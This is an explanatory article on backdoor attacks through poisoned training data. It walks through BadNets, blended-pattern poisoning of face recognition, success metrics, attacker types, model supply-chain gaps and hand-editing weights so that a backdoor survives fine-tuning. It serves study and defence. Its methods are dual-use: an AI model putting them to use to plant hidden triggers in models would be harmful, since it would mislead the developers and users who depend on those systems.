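# Backdoor attacks through poisoned training data: BadNets, label-consistent poisoning and the defences they led to

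## What a backdoor is and how poisoned training data creates one

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger might be a small patch in the corner of a photograph, a pair of glasses on a face or a phrase in a text. When the trigger is present, the model gives an answer that the attacker picked in advance (the target label), but otherwise it works as its owner expects. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds a few altered examples, or poisoned samples, to the training data.

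The term "backdoor" comes from computer security, where it means malicious code that, for instance, lets in anyone who types a certain password. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) applied the term to neural networks by analogy. In both cases the system behaves normally on normal inputs, and only someone who knows the secret can exploit it. But a poisoned network contains no malicious code to find, because the developer's own training program, running as written, produces the backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) had already described the basic method for deep networks that year, in which the attacker stamps a trigger on some training images and changes their labels.

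### How a classifier learns, and learns the wrong thing

An image classifier might sort small photographs into ten classes, such as birds, frogs and horses. A classifier like this is usually trained on CIFAR-10, a public dataset with 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class. The classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an image $x$, as a long list of pixel values, and returns a label $y$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, which are learned during training.

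Inside, the network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a table of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The numbers in $a_i$ are the layer's activations. The vector of activations in one of the later layers is the image's feature representation. A last step turns this vector into ten probabilities, and the network chooses the label with the highest probability. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the network as two parts, a feature extractor that computes the representation and a classifier that uses it to predict the label.

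Training needs a measure of error. The loss $\mathcal{L}(x, y, \theta)$ is low when the network gives high probability to the label $y$ and high when it does not, and training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{\mathcal{L}(x_1, y_1, \theta) + \dots + \mathcal{L}(x_n, y_n, \theta)}{n}$$

Stochastic gradient descent searches for parameters that give a low loss. It computes the gradient (the direction in parameter space that raises the loss fastest) on a small random batch of training images, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. The developer then measures accuracy on images held back from training.

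That formula doesn't check whether a label is right. Suppose an attacker takes some photographs of frogs and horses, puts a small black-and-white pattern in one corner of each, labels them all "bird" and adds them to the training set. The pattern is easy to learn, and it is the only thing that ties these images to "bird", because their content contradicts the label. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains the basic attack this way. With the usual loss functions, each update also gives more weight to examples that the model currently gets wrong, as *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) points out. The model gets a frog labelled "bird" wrong for as long as it relies on the frog to classify the image, so a few poisoned images can move the parameters more than their number would suggest. After training, the model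 classifies a new photograph of a horse as "bird" if the pattern is in its corner.

A backdoored model can still classify images without the trigger correctly. Gu and his co-authors explain this by imagining two networks, one that classifies images normally and one that only detects the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the first network's output when the second detects the trigger. The attacker usually can't add a second network, because the user fixes the architecture, so a single set of weights has to do both jobs, which large networks have enough capacity to do.

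Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, put the attacker's problem into one expression. Let $\mathcal{D}_t$ be the training set and $\mathcal{D}_s$ the part of it that the attacker poisons. The attacker wants to minimise

$$R_s(\mathcal{D}_t - \mathcal{D}_s) + \lambda_1 R_b(\mathcal{D}_s) + \lambda_2 R_p(\mathcal{D}_s)$$

where $R_s$ is the error rate on clean images, $R_b$ is the rate at which triggered images fail to get the label the attacker wants, and $R_p$ is the rate at which a person or a program could spot the poisoned images. The two $\lambda$s set how much each failure matters. The simplest attack ignores detection ($\lambda_2 = 0$) and has $\lambda_1 = |\mathcal{D}_s| / |\mathcal{D}_t - \mathcal{D}_s|$. Multiply through by the number of clean images and what remains is the total count of errors on the poisoned training set. Ordinary training already drives that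 down (or rather a smooth stand-in for it, the loss), so the victim solves the attacker's optimisation problem without knowing it.

Two other image sets recur in this research. MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, also in ten classes, and Gu and his co-authors ran their first experiments on it. ImageNet is a much larger collection of bigger photographs, and standard software libraries include models already trained on it. Results don't always carry over from small images to large ones. Goldblum and colleagues describe a benchmark of poisoning methods in which the method that did best on CIFAR-10 did worse than another on a set with larger images.

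### What a poisoner may want

Poisoning is older than backdoors. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known case to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Early attacks aimed to make a system useless by lowering its overall accuracy. In a spam-filter attack from 2008, for example, the poisoner filled messages labelled as spam with words from legitimate mail, and the filter then scored legitimate mail as more likely to be spam. NIST calls this availability poisoning; other authors call it "indiscriminate". Its drawback for the attacker is that the developer can see the damage in the ordinary accuracy figures. It also tends to work better on simple models. Tsipras and his co-authors note that an expressive network can memorise bad examples and still do well on clean data, although NIST lists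 some attacks of this kind on neural networks.

Another kind of attacker wants the model to give wrong answers only on particular test inputs. Goldblum and colleagues cite an attack that changes how a speech recognition system classifies one particular digit when one particular person says it. The attacker alters the training data and leaves the test recording unchanged. This is almost trivial for an attacker who controls the labels and can insert several mislabelled examples. NIST says this is why research on the problem concentrates on attackers who do not control labels.

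To use a backdoor, an attacker must first alter the training data and later add the trigger to a test input. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require access to both. This extra access lets the attacker control the model's output on inputs that did not exist when the data was poisoned, such as any new photograph that carries the trigger.

Papers on backdoors define "targeted" differently. Chen and colleagues call their backdoor attack targeted because it steers the model towards a chosen output label, rather than lowering its accuracy in general. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry reserve the word for attacks on chosen test inputs, which they distinguish from backdoors. In *BadNets*, a backdoor is targeted if the attacker specifies the output and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. Cinà and colleagues avoid this confusion by separating attack specificity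 (which inputs the attack affects) from error specificity (which wrong answer it produces). In those terms, the CIFAR-10 example is specific about the error, which is always "bird", but the attacker can use any photograph.

### Measuring an attack

The main measure is the attack success rate. Write $T(x)$ for the image $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ for its true label and $c$ for the target label. The attack success rate is then

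$$\Pr\left[\, f_\theta(T(x)) = c \mid y \neq c \,\right]$$

This formula gives the share of test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) omits the condition after the bar, so when the target class is "bird", it counts a real bird classified as "bird" as a success. With ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger would score 10% on that version and zero on the one above. The two versions hardly differ near 100%, but when a defence is reported to have reduced an attack's score to 10%, readers need to know which one was used to tell whether the attack still works at all.

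Chen and colleagues also measure the success rate with a wrong key, meaning an input that carries a different pattern from the real trigger. For a good attack this rate should be zero, since otherwise anyone might set off the backdoor by accident.

An attacker also has to keep clean accuracy high, meaning accuracy on ordinary test images without the trigger. In the setting of *BadNets*, the user tests the model on a private validation set, which the attacker never sees, and rejects it if its accuracy is below some threshold $a^*$. The threshold may come from experience, a contract, or the accuracy of a simpler model that the user trained in-house. This test doesn't reveal the backdoor because the validation images don't contain the trigger.

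Researchers report how much data an attacker must poison as the poisoning rate, which can be a share of one class or of the whole training set. If an attacker poisons 75 images in one CIFAR-10 class, the rate is 75 / 5,000 = 1.5% of the class, or 75 / 50,000 = 0.15% of the whole training set. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* uses the first convention for its own attack and the second when it reproduces the older one, although the number of images is the same. Comparing rates without checking the denominator can rank two attacks in the wrong order, because 1.5% of a class is 75 images while 1% of the whole set is 500.

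### Who the attacker may be

A hired trainer is the attacker with the most direct control over training. Training is expensive, so a user sends an architecture and a dataset to an outside company and gets back a set of parameters. Gu and his co-authors assume a dishonest trainer can add samples, change settings such as the learning rate, or write the parameters by hand. The trainer can't return a different architecture, because the user would notice.

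A supplier of pretrained models has even more freedom because it also designs the network. The user downloads the model and adapts it to a new task, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. The supplier does not control this step. If the user keeps the feature extractor unchanged and retrains only the last layer, a backdoor in the extractor can survive. Goldblum and colleagues report that a basic backdoor almost disappears if the user retrains the whole network. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed AI practitioners and found that 48.1% used third-party models and then fine-tuned them, while 24.3% said they used no third-party models. These figures measure exposure, not how often anyone has supplied a bad model.

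An attacker who only contributes data has the least power and is probably the hardest to keep out. It may be an insider on a data-collection team, or a stranger who posts images on the web and waits for a scraper to collect them. Papers differ on how much this attacker knows. Chen and colleagues assume no knowledge of the model or the rest of the training set. Tsipras and colleagues mostly assume full knowledge of the architecture and training procedure, plus access to similar data. They argue that this is reasonable because most developers use the same standard architectures and public datasets exist for most kinds of input. Even then, the attacker has no access to the victim's training run and computes any changes to the images on a surrogate model that stands in for the victim's.

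Contributors also differ in whether they choose the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the label. An attacker who can only submit files cannot create a backdoor that depends on wrong labels.

| Attacker | Can change | Cannot change | What the user still controls |
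|---|---|---|---|
| Hired trainer | Training data, training procedure, parameters | Architecture, the user's validation set | The finished model and the inputs it receives |
| Supplier of a pretrained model | Everything about the original model | The user's later fine-tuning and input processing | Fine-tuning and inputs; inputs alone if the model sits behind an online service |
| Data contributor | Some training samples, sometimes their labels | Architecture, training procedure, parameters | Everything, including the right to discard data |

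Li and colleagues infer from this ordering that the trainer and the supplier can also use an attack that needs only poisoned data. The order is reversed for defences. A developer who holds the training data can also use a defence that works on a finished model, but someone who never receives the data cannot use a method for cleaning it.

### Backdoors and adversarial perturbations

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker puts into a neural network. People often confuse it with the better-known adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input, computed to make a model misclassify it. Adversarial perturbations work on models that nobody has tampered with, and *BadNets* describes the perturbed inputs as bugs in such models.

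An attacker using a perturbation needs no access to training but has to compute the perturbation, usually afresh for each image, and the computation determines the pattern. A backdoor attacker can choose any pattern, and the same one works on any input and on different models trained on the poisoned data. Researchers have used glasses for both kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues note that earlier perturbation attacks on face recognition needed glasses specially made for each wearer, whereas their own backdoor used ordinary commercial glasses that anyone could wear. However, some perturbations also work on many images and carry over between models, though Goldblum and colleagues judge them less effective.

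Gu and his co-authors expected that a fix for adversarial perturbations would not also fix backdoors. They argued, persuasively, that a backdoor relies on what neural networks are meant to do, which is to recognise some property of an input and treat that input differently.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of computing a perturbation, changes the input in many small steps, each in a direction that raises the model's loss. After each step it moves the result back, if necessary, to within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the original input, so that the total change stays small. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the update as

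$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta, x^t, y_{\text{true}})\right)\right)$$

where $J$ is the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the move back into the permitted region. (Despite the name, the method climbs the loss.) *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used PGD both to attack networks and to train them to withstand attack. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry found another use for it: they applied it to training images, before adding the trigger.

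## BadNets: adding a trigger and changing the label

A dishonest trainer in *BadNets* has to meet two conditions, which Gu and colleagues write as formulas. The parameters $\theta_{adv}$ that the user receives must pass the user's accuracy test,

$$\text{accuracy}(f_{\theta_{adv}}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

and for every image $x$ that contains the trigger they must give the attacker's answer:

$$f_{\theta_{adv}}(x) = l(x) \neq f_{\theta^*}(x)$$

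Here $D_{valid}$ is the user's validation set, $a^*$ is the user's accuracy threshold, $\theta^*$ is the parameters that honest training would have produced, and $l(x)$ is the label the attacker wants for $x$. Because $l$ depends on the image, the attacker can choose one target label for every image or a different wrong label for each class.

The attack itself takes four steps:

1. Pick a random share of the training images and copy them.
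2. Stamp the trigger on the copies.
3. Give each copy the label the attacker wants.
4. Add the copies to the training set and train the user's architecture on all of it.

The original images stay in the training set with their correct labels. The network therefore trains on two copies of some images, one plain and one stamped with the trigger, and only the trigger can explain why their labels differ.

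### Why validation on clean data misses the backdoor

Validation images don't contain the trigger, so collecting more of them gives a user a more precise estimate of accuracy on clean images but doesn't show how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

Wrong labels in the training data normally hurt clean accuracy, but those in a *BadNets* attack barely do. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared both cases on the MNIST digits using logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Trained on clean data, it classified 90.05% of clean test digits correctly. When they gave random wrong labels to 20% of the training images, its accuracy fell by 7 percentage points. When they instead poisoned 20% in the *BadNets* way, adding a white 3 × 3 square in the bottom-right corner and changing the label to 0, clean accuracy fell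 by a quarter of a point, and the classifier labelled 98.8% of triggered digits from the other classes as 0. The classifier can use the square to fit the poisoned images separately, whereas it can fit randomly mislabelled images only by treating ordinary digits differently.

A linear classifier can learn a backdoor and still classify clean images correctly. It scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values. Gu and colleagues had checked that the bottom-right corner of MNIST images, where they put their triggers, is always dark. The weights on those pixels don't help tell clean digits apart, so training can set them to whatever values make the model classify an image with a white square there as a 0. A backdoor this simple doesn't need a deep network. Khan and Abusaqer tested three simple kinds of model on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and measured attack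 success rates from 96.7% to 100% at poisoning rates of 5% to 20%. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.3 points, for a linear model on the clothing images at the highest poisoning rate.

Gu and colleagues draw a similar contrast with an earlier attack on collaborative training, in which many users contribute data to one model. In that attack, poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify one class 99% of the time. These errors occurred on ordinary images of that class, so a validation set would reveal them.

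### Handwritten digits

The first *BadNets* experiments used a standard MNIST digit classifier with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. A convolutional layer slides small pattern detectors called filters across the image, and in a fully connected layer every output depends on every input. When trained on clean data, the network classifies 99.5% of clean digits correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom-right corner. That corner is dark in every original image, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by chance.

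In the single-target attack, the attacker wants the network to read a triggered digit $i$ as some other digit $j$. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 such pairs with the single-pixel trigger. In the 2019 journal version, they reported that these networks had error rates on clean images of between 0.45% and 0.67%, against 0.5% for the honestly trained network, so even the worst attack raised the error by only 0.17 points. They counted errors on triggered images against the attacker's label, so a low error means the attack worked. The highest such error was 0.09%, for the attack that turned 1s into 5s. This is roughly one image, as MNIST has about a thousand test images per digit. These triggered-image errors cover only the digit that the attacker chose to relabel, whereas the attack success rate is usually averaged over every class except the target.

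The all-to-all attack changes the label of every triggered digit $i$ to $i+1$. This is harder to learn than a single target label, because the network has to recognise the digit as well as detect the bright pixel. The average error on triggered images was 0.56%. On clean images it was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of the network trained on clean data. The digit 9 had the highest error in both networks, at 1.19% in the one trained on clean data and 0.99% in the backdoored one, both with and without the trigger. It looks as if the backdoored network recognises digits in much the same way with or without the trigger, and the trigger changes only the label it assigns.

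Gu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned images in the training set, reporting results for 10%, 33% and 50%. Their method can't exceed 50%, which requires adding a poisoned copy of every training image. A larger share lowered the error on triggered images and raised it on clean ones. The attack still worked at 10%, the lowest share they reported, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it needs that much.

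### Traffic signs and a Post-it note

The second set of experiments used photographs from a car-mounted camera. The network was Faster R-CNN, an object detector that finds regions that might contain a sign and then classifies each one. Its training data was a public set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, in which each sign had a label and a box marking its position. Gu and colleagues reduced the labels to three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs.

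In its traffic-sign experiments, BadNets used three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed towards the bottom of the sign: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The bounding boxes in the dataset were used to scale the sticker to each sign, but the sticker could not be matched to the sign's angle. In the single-target attack, BadNets relabelled stop signs bearing a sticker as speed-limit signs and trained a separate network for each sticker.

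| Network | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues say in their introduction that the loss of clean accuracy is under 1%. This is true for the yellow square and the flower, but the bomb lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points on average and by 12 points on speed-limit signs, the target class. A user who set the threshold $a^*$ on average accuracy might accept this network, but one who checked each class separately would have reason to suspect a problem.

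A second attack gave each triggered sign a randomly chosen wrong label. The backdoored network's accuracy on signs with the yellow square was 1.3%. Guessing among three classes would score about 33%, so the network must still have been telling the signs apart to be wrong this often. The honest network's accuracy also fell on signs with the yellow square, from 90.0% to 82.0%, so a little of the drop comes from the sticker covering part of the sign.

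All of these stickers existed only in software. To try a real one, Gu and colleagues put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, photographed it and ran the picture through the backdoored network, which classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note off afterwards and had made sure that no cars were around.)

The Post-it result comes from one photograph of one sign, and a later test had the opposite result. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports a test on photographs of triggered CIFAR-10 images, taken from near and far. The plain *BadNets* attack failed in every photograph shown, while an enhanced version succeeded. The difference may come from the training data. Road signs appear at many distances, and Gu and colleagues scaled the sticker with the sign, so their network learned the trigger at many sizes. A network trained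 only with a stamp of fixed size in a fixed corner gets no training on other sizes. If this is right, the Post-it result depends largely on that dataset and is weaker evidence about physical backdoors in general.

### What the trigger does inside the network

Gu and his co-authors pictured a backdoored network as two networks in one, an ordinary classifier and a trigger detector that can override it. They then looked for the detector.

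BadNets reports signs of the backdoor in the first layer of its digit networks, which has 16 filters. When these filters are drawn as small images, a few in each network appear to respond only to the trigger, whether it is a single pixel or a pattern.

The sign networks had no such filters in the first layer. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because the stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so no single small filter could match them all. Early layers of an image network tend to detect edges and patches of colour, which later layers combine into more complex shapes, and the network might build its sticker detector the same way. Gu and colleagues therefore examined the last convolutional layer, taking the difference between its average activations on clean images and on triggered images. Three groups of neurons were active on triggered images and nearly inactive on clean ones, while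 the trigger hardly affected the rest of the layer.

This fits the two-network picture well, but it compares averages, and Gu and colleagues made the comparison on the network trained with random wrong labels. They did not switch the neurons off to see whether the backdoor disappeared. They suggested that a defender could look for parts of a network that never activate during validation, and later defences applied this idea by pruning such neurons.

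### Retraining on Swedish signs

BadNets used the neurons to strengthen its attack. In the last experiment, a user downloads the backdoored network for US traffic signs and adapts it to Swedish signs without the attacker's involvement. The user keeps the convolutional layers, increases the number of output classes from three to five and retrains the fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

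The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for a network that started from an unpoisoned US model. On signs with the sticker, it scored 61.6%, 8.6 points below the other network's 70.2%. The backdoor had survived in a weaker form, and it now caused general errors instead of a wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

A likely reason is that gradient descent updates each weight in proportion to the activation that feeds into it. If the trigger neurons stay near zero on clean Swedish signs, the weights leading out of them hardly change from the random values they had when retraining began. When a sticker appears, these neurons activate and add a more or less random amount to the score of each class. That would make many answers wrong, but the attacker couldn't choose which wrong answers the network gives. The effect also depends on the user not retraining the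 convolutional layers, which fits the finding by Goldblum and colleagues that a basic backdoor almost disappears when the user retrains everything.

Gu and colleagues then edited the network by hand before uploading it. They multiplied the weights and biases that feed the three groups of neurons by a factor $k$. These neurons use the function $\phi(z) = \max(0, z)$, for which

$$\phi\big(k(wa + b)\big) = k\,\phi(wa + b)$$

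when $k$ is positive, so their activations also grow by a factor of $k$. The user then retrained each edited network on Swedish signs as before.

| Network before retraining | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Poisoned, not edited ($k = 1$) | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Poisoned, $k = 10$ | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Poisoned, $k = 20$ | 68.3% | 45.1% |
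| Poisoned, $k = 50$ | 62.4% | 34.3% |
| Poisoned, $k = 100$ | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The abstract of *BadNets* reports an average accuracy drop of 25% for the Swedish network. That figure is for the version with $k = 20$ and matches the gap between the honest network's 70.2% and this version's 45.1% on signs with the sticker, so it measures the combined effect of poisoning and hand-editing. The same comparison for poisoning alone gives the 8.6 points above. Gu and colleagues say the edit lowers clean accuracy by 3 points, which seems too low. In their own table, the edited network's accuracy on clean signs is 4.4 points below the honest network's and 6.6 points below that of the same network without the edit.

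In the table, clean accuracy falls steadily as $k$ grows, so some clean Swedish signs probably activate the neurons that are multiplied by $k$. Gu and colleagues describe these neurons as active if and only if the trigger is present. If that were strictly true, their activations on clean images would be zero, and multiplying them by $k$ would have no effect.

### The model supply chain

The Swedish attack matters only if people build on networks whose origin they haven't checked. Gu and colleagues call the route from a model's trainer to its users the model supply chain, by analogy with physical goods. They examined two popular parts of it and found ordinary carelessness about downloads, which has nothing to do with machine learning.

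The Caffe Model Zoo was a wiki page for users of Caffe, a deep-learning framework. It listed a few dozen trained models, and each entry typically linked to a short description with a download address and a hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. But 20 of the 27 descriptions that Gu and colleagues checked for the journal version had no hash. One popular model, with 63 stars and 25 comments on the code-sharing site GitHub, had a hash that didn't match its file, and none of the commenters mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues guess that the model's author had updated it and forgotten the hash. Caffe came with a script that downloaded models and checked them correctly, but it failed on 22 of the 27, so most users were probably downloading by hand.

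Keras, another framework, downloaded its models automatically and stored a hash for each, but because of a bug, its download function never checked the models against their hashes. Gu and colleagues replaced one of the stored hashes with zeros, and Keras loaded the model anyway. They reported the bug.

An attacker could exploit these gaps by breaking into the server that held a model, or by swapping the file in transit over an unencrypted connection. The simplest way was to edit the wiki to link to a backdoored model. A hash gives no protection in that case, because the attacker can publish a matching hash for the backdoored file, so Gu and colleagues recommended digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

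General tools took years to arrive. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a library, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation, for signing models of any format or size and checking the signatures. They wrote that nothing on the public model hubs yet showed whether an uploaded model matched what its trainers had intended. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that attackers had already exploited some of the weaknesses in the model supply chain. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA now signs the models in its own catalogue, but verifying them on download is still a manual step.

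The supply chain has since grown, and Hugging Face, the largest model hub, now hosts over two million models. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for code that used 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had publicly flagged as unsafe. They found that 3,757 of these models (22.1%) were each referenced by at least one open-source project. They also analysed recurring patterns in the code that loads the models, and none included a check of the model's origin.

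These numbers show how carelessly people adopt models, but they are little help in estimating how many *BadNets* backdoors are in circulation. The scanner checks for threats such as malicious code that runs when a user loads the file. It also has a category for backdoors, but Nguyen and colleagues define these as hidden changes to the architecture. A *BadNets* attack leaves the architecture unchanged and puts the backdoor in the weights. A signature would not expose the backdoor either if the person who signed the model also poisoned it. Gu and colleagues accepted this, and treated detecting backdoors in models from untrusted sources as a separate and harder problem.

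### How few images are enough

The attacker in *BadNets* is a hired trainer with complete control of the training. Gu and colleagues needed that control in some of the digit attacks, where they had to change the step size and batch size to make the training error converge. The attacker can also use obviously wrong labels, because the user receives only the finished parameters. Such an attacker has little reason to limit the number of poisoned images, which is presumably why *BadNets* does not look for the smallest number that works.

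The number of poisoned images matters a great deal to an attacker who can only slip images into someone else's dataset. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry therefore repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 and varied that number. They trained a residual network, a standard architecture for images, and did not adjust the ordinary training procedure to help the attack.

About 75 mislabelled images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough to make the attack very effective. The lowest share *BadNets* reports is 10%, which would be 5,000 images in a dataset of this size. The two experiments used different images and networks, so 75 might not have been enough for the digits or the road signs. Still, the result shows that the backdoor doesn't need a large share of the data or any control over the training run.

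The labels were still a problem because anyone who looked through the data could see that most of the 75 images were mislabelled, such as a frog marked as a bird.

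## Poisoning without control of the training

Chen and colleagues studied an attacker who, unlike the hired trainer in *BadNets*, knows nothing about the model or the rest of its training data and can add only a few samples. Their example is an insider at a company that has replaced its badge readers with face recognition. The insider adds a few photographs to the training data. When the insider later stands in front of the camera, the system misidentifies them as an employee with more access and lets them into the building.

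The attacker chooses a target label (the employee to impersonate), a key $k$ (Chen and colleagues' word for the trigger), and a rule $\Sigma$ that turns the key into a set of images, $\Sigma(k)$. Chen and colleagues count the attack as successful if the model assigns the target label to a high share of those images, say above 90%. They tried two kinds of key: a single photograph, and a pattern that the attacker can add to any photograph.

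### What the attacker still has to know

Even this attacker needs suitable images and a label that exists in the victim's system. Chen and colleagues took both from one public dataset, which they split into non-overlapping sets of images for training, making poisoned samples and testing. But the images are frames from 3,425 YouTube videos, so the attacker's images probably come from the same videos as the victim's. A real outsider would have to use less similar images.

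Later papers use "black-box" for attackers who know more than this. *Diversity Matters* (2026) applies the term to an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's model but has the entire clean training set and uses a public pretrained network to pick the images to poison. The attacker in *SCR* (2026) is closer to the insider, as a data contributor who can also change labels if the attack needs it.

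*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) objects that poisoning a face recognition system is "far from feasible", because attackers often know nothing about the system and can't change the data behind a pretrained model. Chen's attacker doesn't need to know the model, so only the objection about access applies to this attack, and its force depends on how the company sets up its system. The networks in these experiments have one output per person, so someone has to train at least the last layer on photographs of the staff, which an insider can poison. If the company instead buys a finished model and only adds faces to its database, the insider has no training data to poison.

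### One photograph as the key

With a single photograph as the key, the backdoor should open for that photograph and for slightly noisy versions of it:

$$\Sigma(k) = \{\, \text{clip}(k + \delta) : \delta \in [-5, 5]^{H \times W \times 3} \,\}$$

Here $H$ and $W$ are the image's height and width, 3 is the number of colour channels, and "clip" keeps every pixel value between 0 and 255. The noise simulates differences between cameras.

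The dataset had around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Chen and colleagues picked one face at random as the key, made five noisy copies, labelled them as a different person and added them to the training data. They then trained DeepID, a nine-layer face-recognition network, in the ordinary way, and tested it on the key and 20 fresh noisy copies. An answer counted only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85, as a security system might require. The attack success rate was 100% in all ten repeats.

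The experiment was lenient in another way, because it shifted pixel values by at most 5 on a scale that runs to 255, and two photographs of the same person in different light differ much more. It shows that a network will memorise one photograph under the wrong name. Chen and colleagues got 100% again with camera photographs of their friends as keys, but they don't report poisoning with one photograph of a person and testing with another, as the insider at the door would need to do.

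Clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, against 97.83% for the network trained on clean data. These figures don't show whether the network still recognised the person in the key photograph. Each person has ten of the 12,830 test images, so misidentifying all of one person's images would lower accuracy by only 0.08 points.

### A pattern blended into the image

A pattern can turn anybody's photograph into a triggered one. The simplest version blends the pattern $k$ into the whole image $x$:

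$$\alpha \cdot k + (1 - \alpha) \cdot x$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. If a pixel is 100 in the photograph and 200 in the pattern, then $\alpha = 0.2$ gives 120. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise as patterns. They blended each more faintly into the poisoned samples than into the test images, because only the poisoned samples have to get past someone who inspects the training data.

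| Pattern | Strength in training | Poisoned samples | Success at test strength 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.26% | 83.00% | not reported |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 92.96% | 99.89% | not reported |
| Random | 0.1 | 115 | 3.38% | 38.48% | 68.88% |
| Random | 0.2 | 115 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| Random | 0.2 | 577 | 6.80% | 75.02% | 99.97% |

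The best-known result here, a 97.43% success rate with 115 poisoned samples and the random pattern, requires test images that are half noise. With the pattern at strength 0.2, as in training, the same network gave the target label for only about half the faces.

The cartoon worked at a much lower training strength, but it is easier to see. At a strength of 0.2, it looks like a watermark, while Chen and colleagues found the random pattern still hard to notice. They showed example images but did not test this with inspectors. Blending also leaves the label wrong, so an inspector who compared a poisoned sample with the other pictures under that name might well spot it.

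Clean accuracy stayed above 97% in nearly every setting. The clearest exception was the cartoon at strength 0.02 with 1,154 samples, where it fell to 95.59%. At that strength, a poisoned image is almost an ordinary face with a wrong label, and the network has little except the face to associate with that label. The drop is therefore probably the same damage that random mislabelling causes.

### Why a faint pattern in training works with a strong one at test time

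A linear model makes the reason easy to see. If its score for the target label is $w \cdot x$, blending in the pattern changes the score by

$$w \cdot \big(\alpha k + (1 - \alpha) x\big) - w \cdot x = \alpha \, w \cdot (k - x)$$

To fit poisoned samples with $\alpha = 0.02$, training has to find weights for which 2% of $w \cdot (k - x)$ is enough to change the answer. The same weights shift the output ten times as far for a test image at $\alpha = 0.2$. A deep network isn't linear, so the factor won't be exactly ten, but the attack's success rate rose with test strength in every setting that Chen and colleagues tried. When they fed in the pattern alone ($\alpha = 1$), the network always gave the target label.

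Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved something similar for networks built from the function $\max(0, z)$ with no added offsets. Their attacker adds a single poisoned sample $x_p$ to the training data, and at test time adds $\alpha$ times that sample to an input $x$. The output of such a network scales with its input, as the hand-edited neurons in *BadNets* did, so

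$$f(x + \alpha x_p) = \alpha \, f\!\left(x_p + \frac{x}{\alpha}\right) \geq \alpha \, f(x_p) - L\,\|x\|$$

where $L$ limits how fast the output can change near $x_p$. (The inequality needs $\alpha$ to be large enough that $x/\alpha$ is a small step.) The network has learned to give $x_p$ a positive score, which means the attacker's class. As $\alpha$ grows, the first term on the right grows with it and the second stays where it is, so eventually every input gets the attacker's class.

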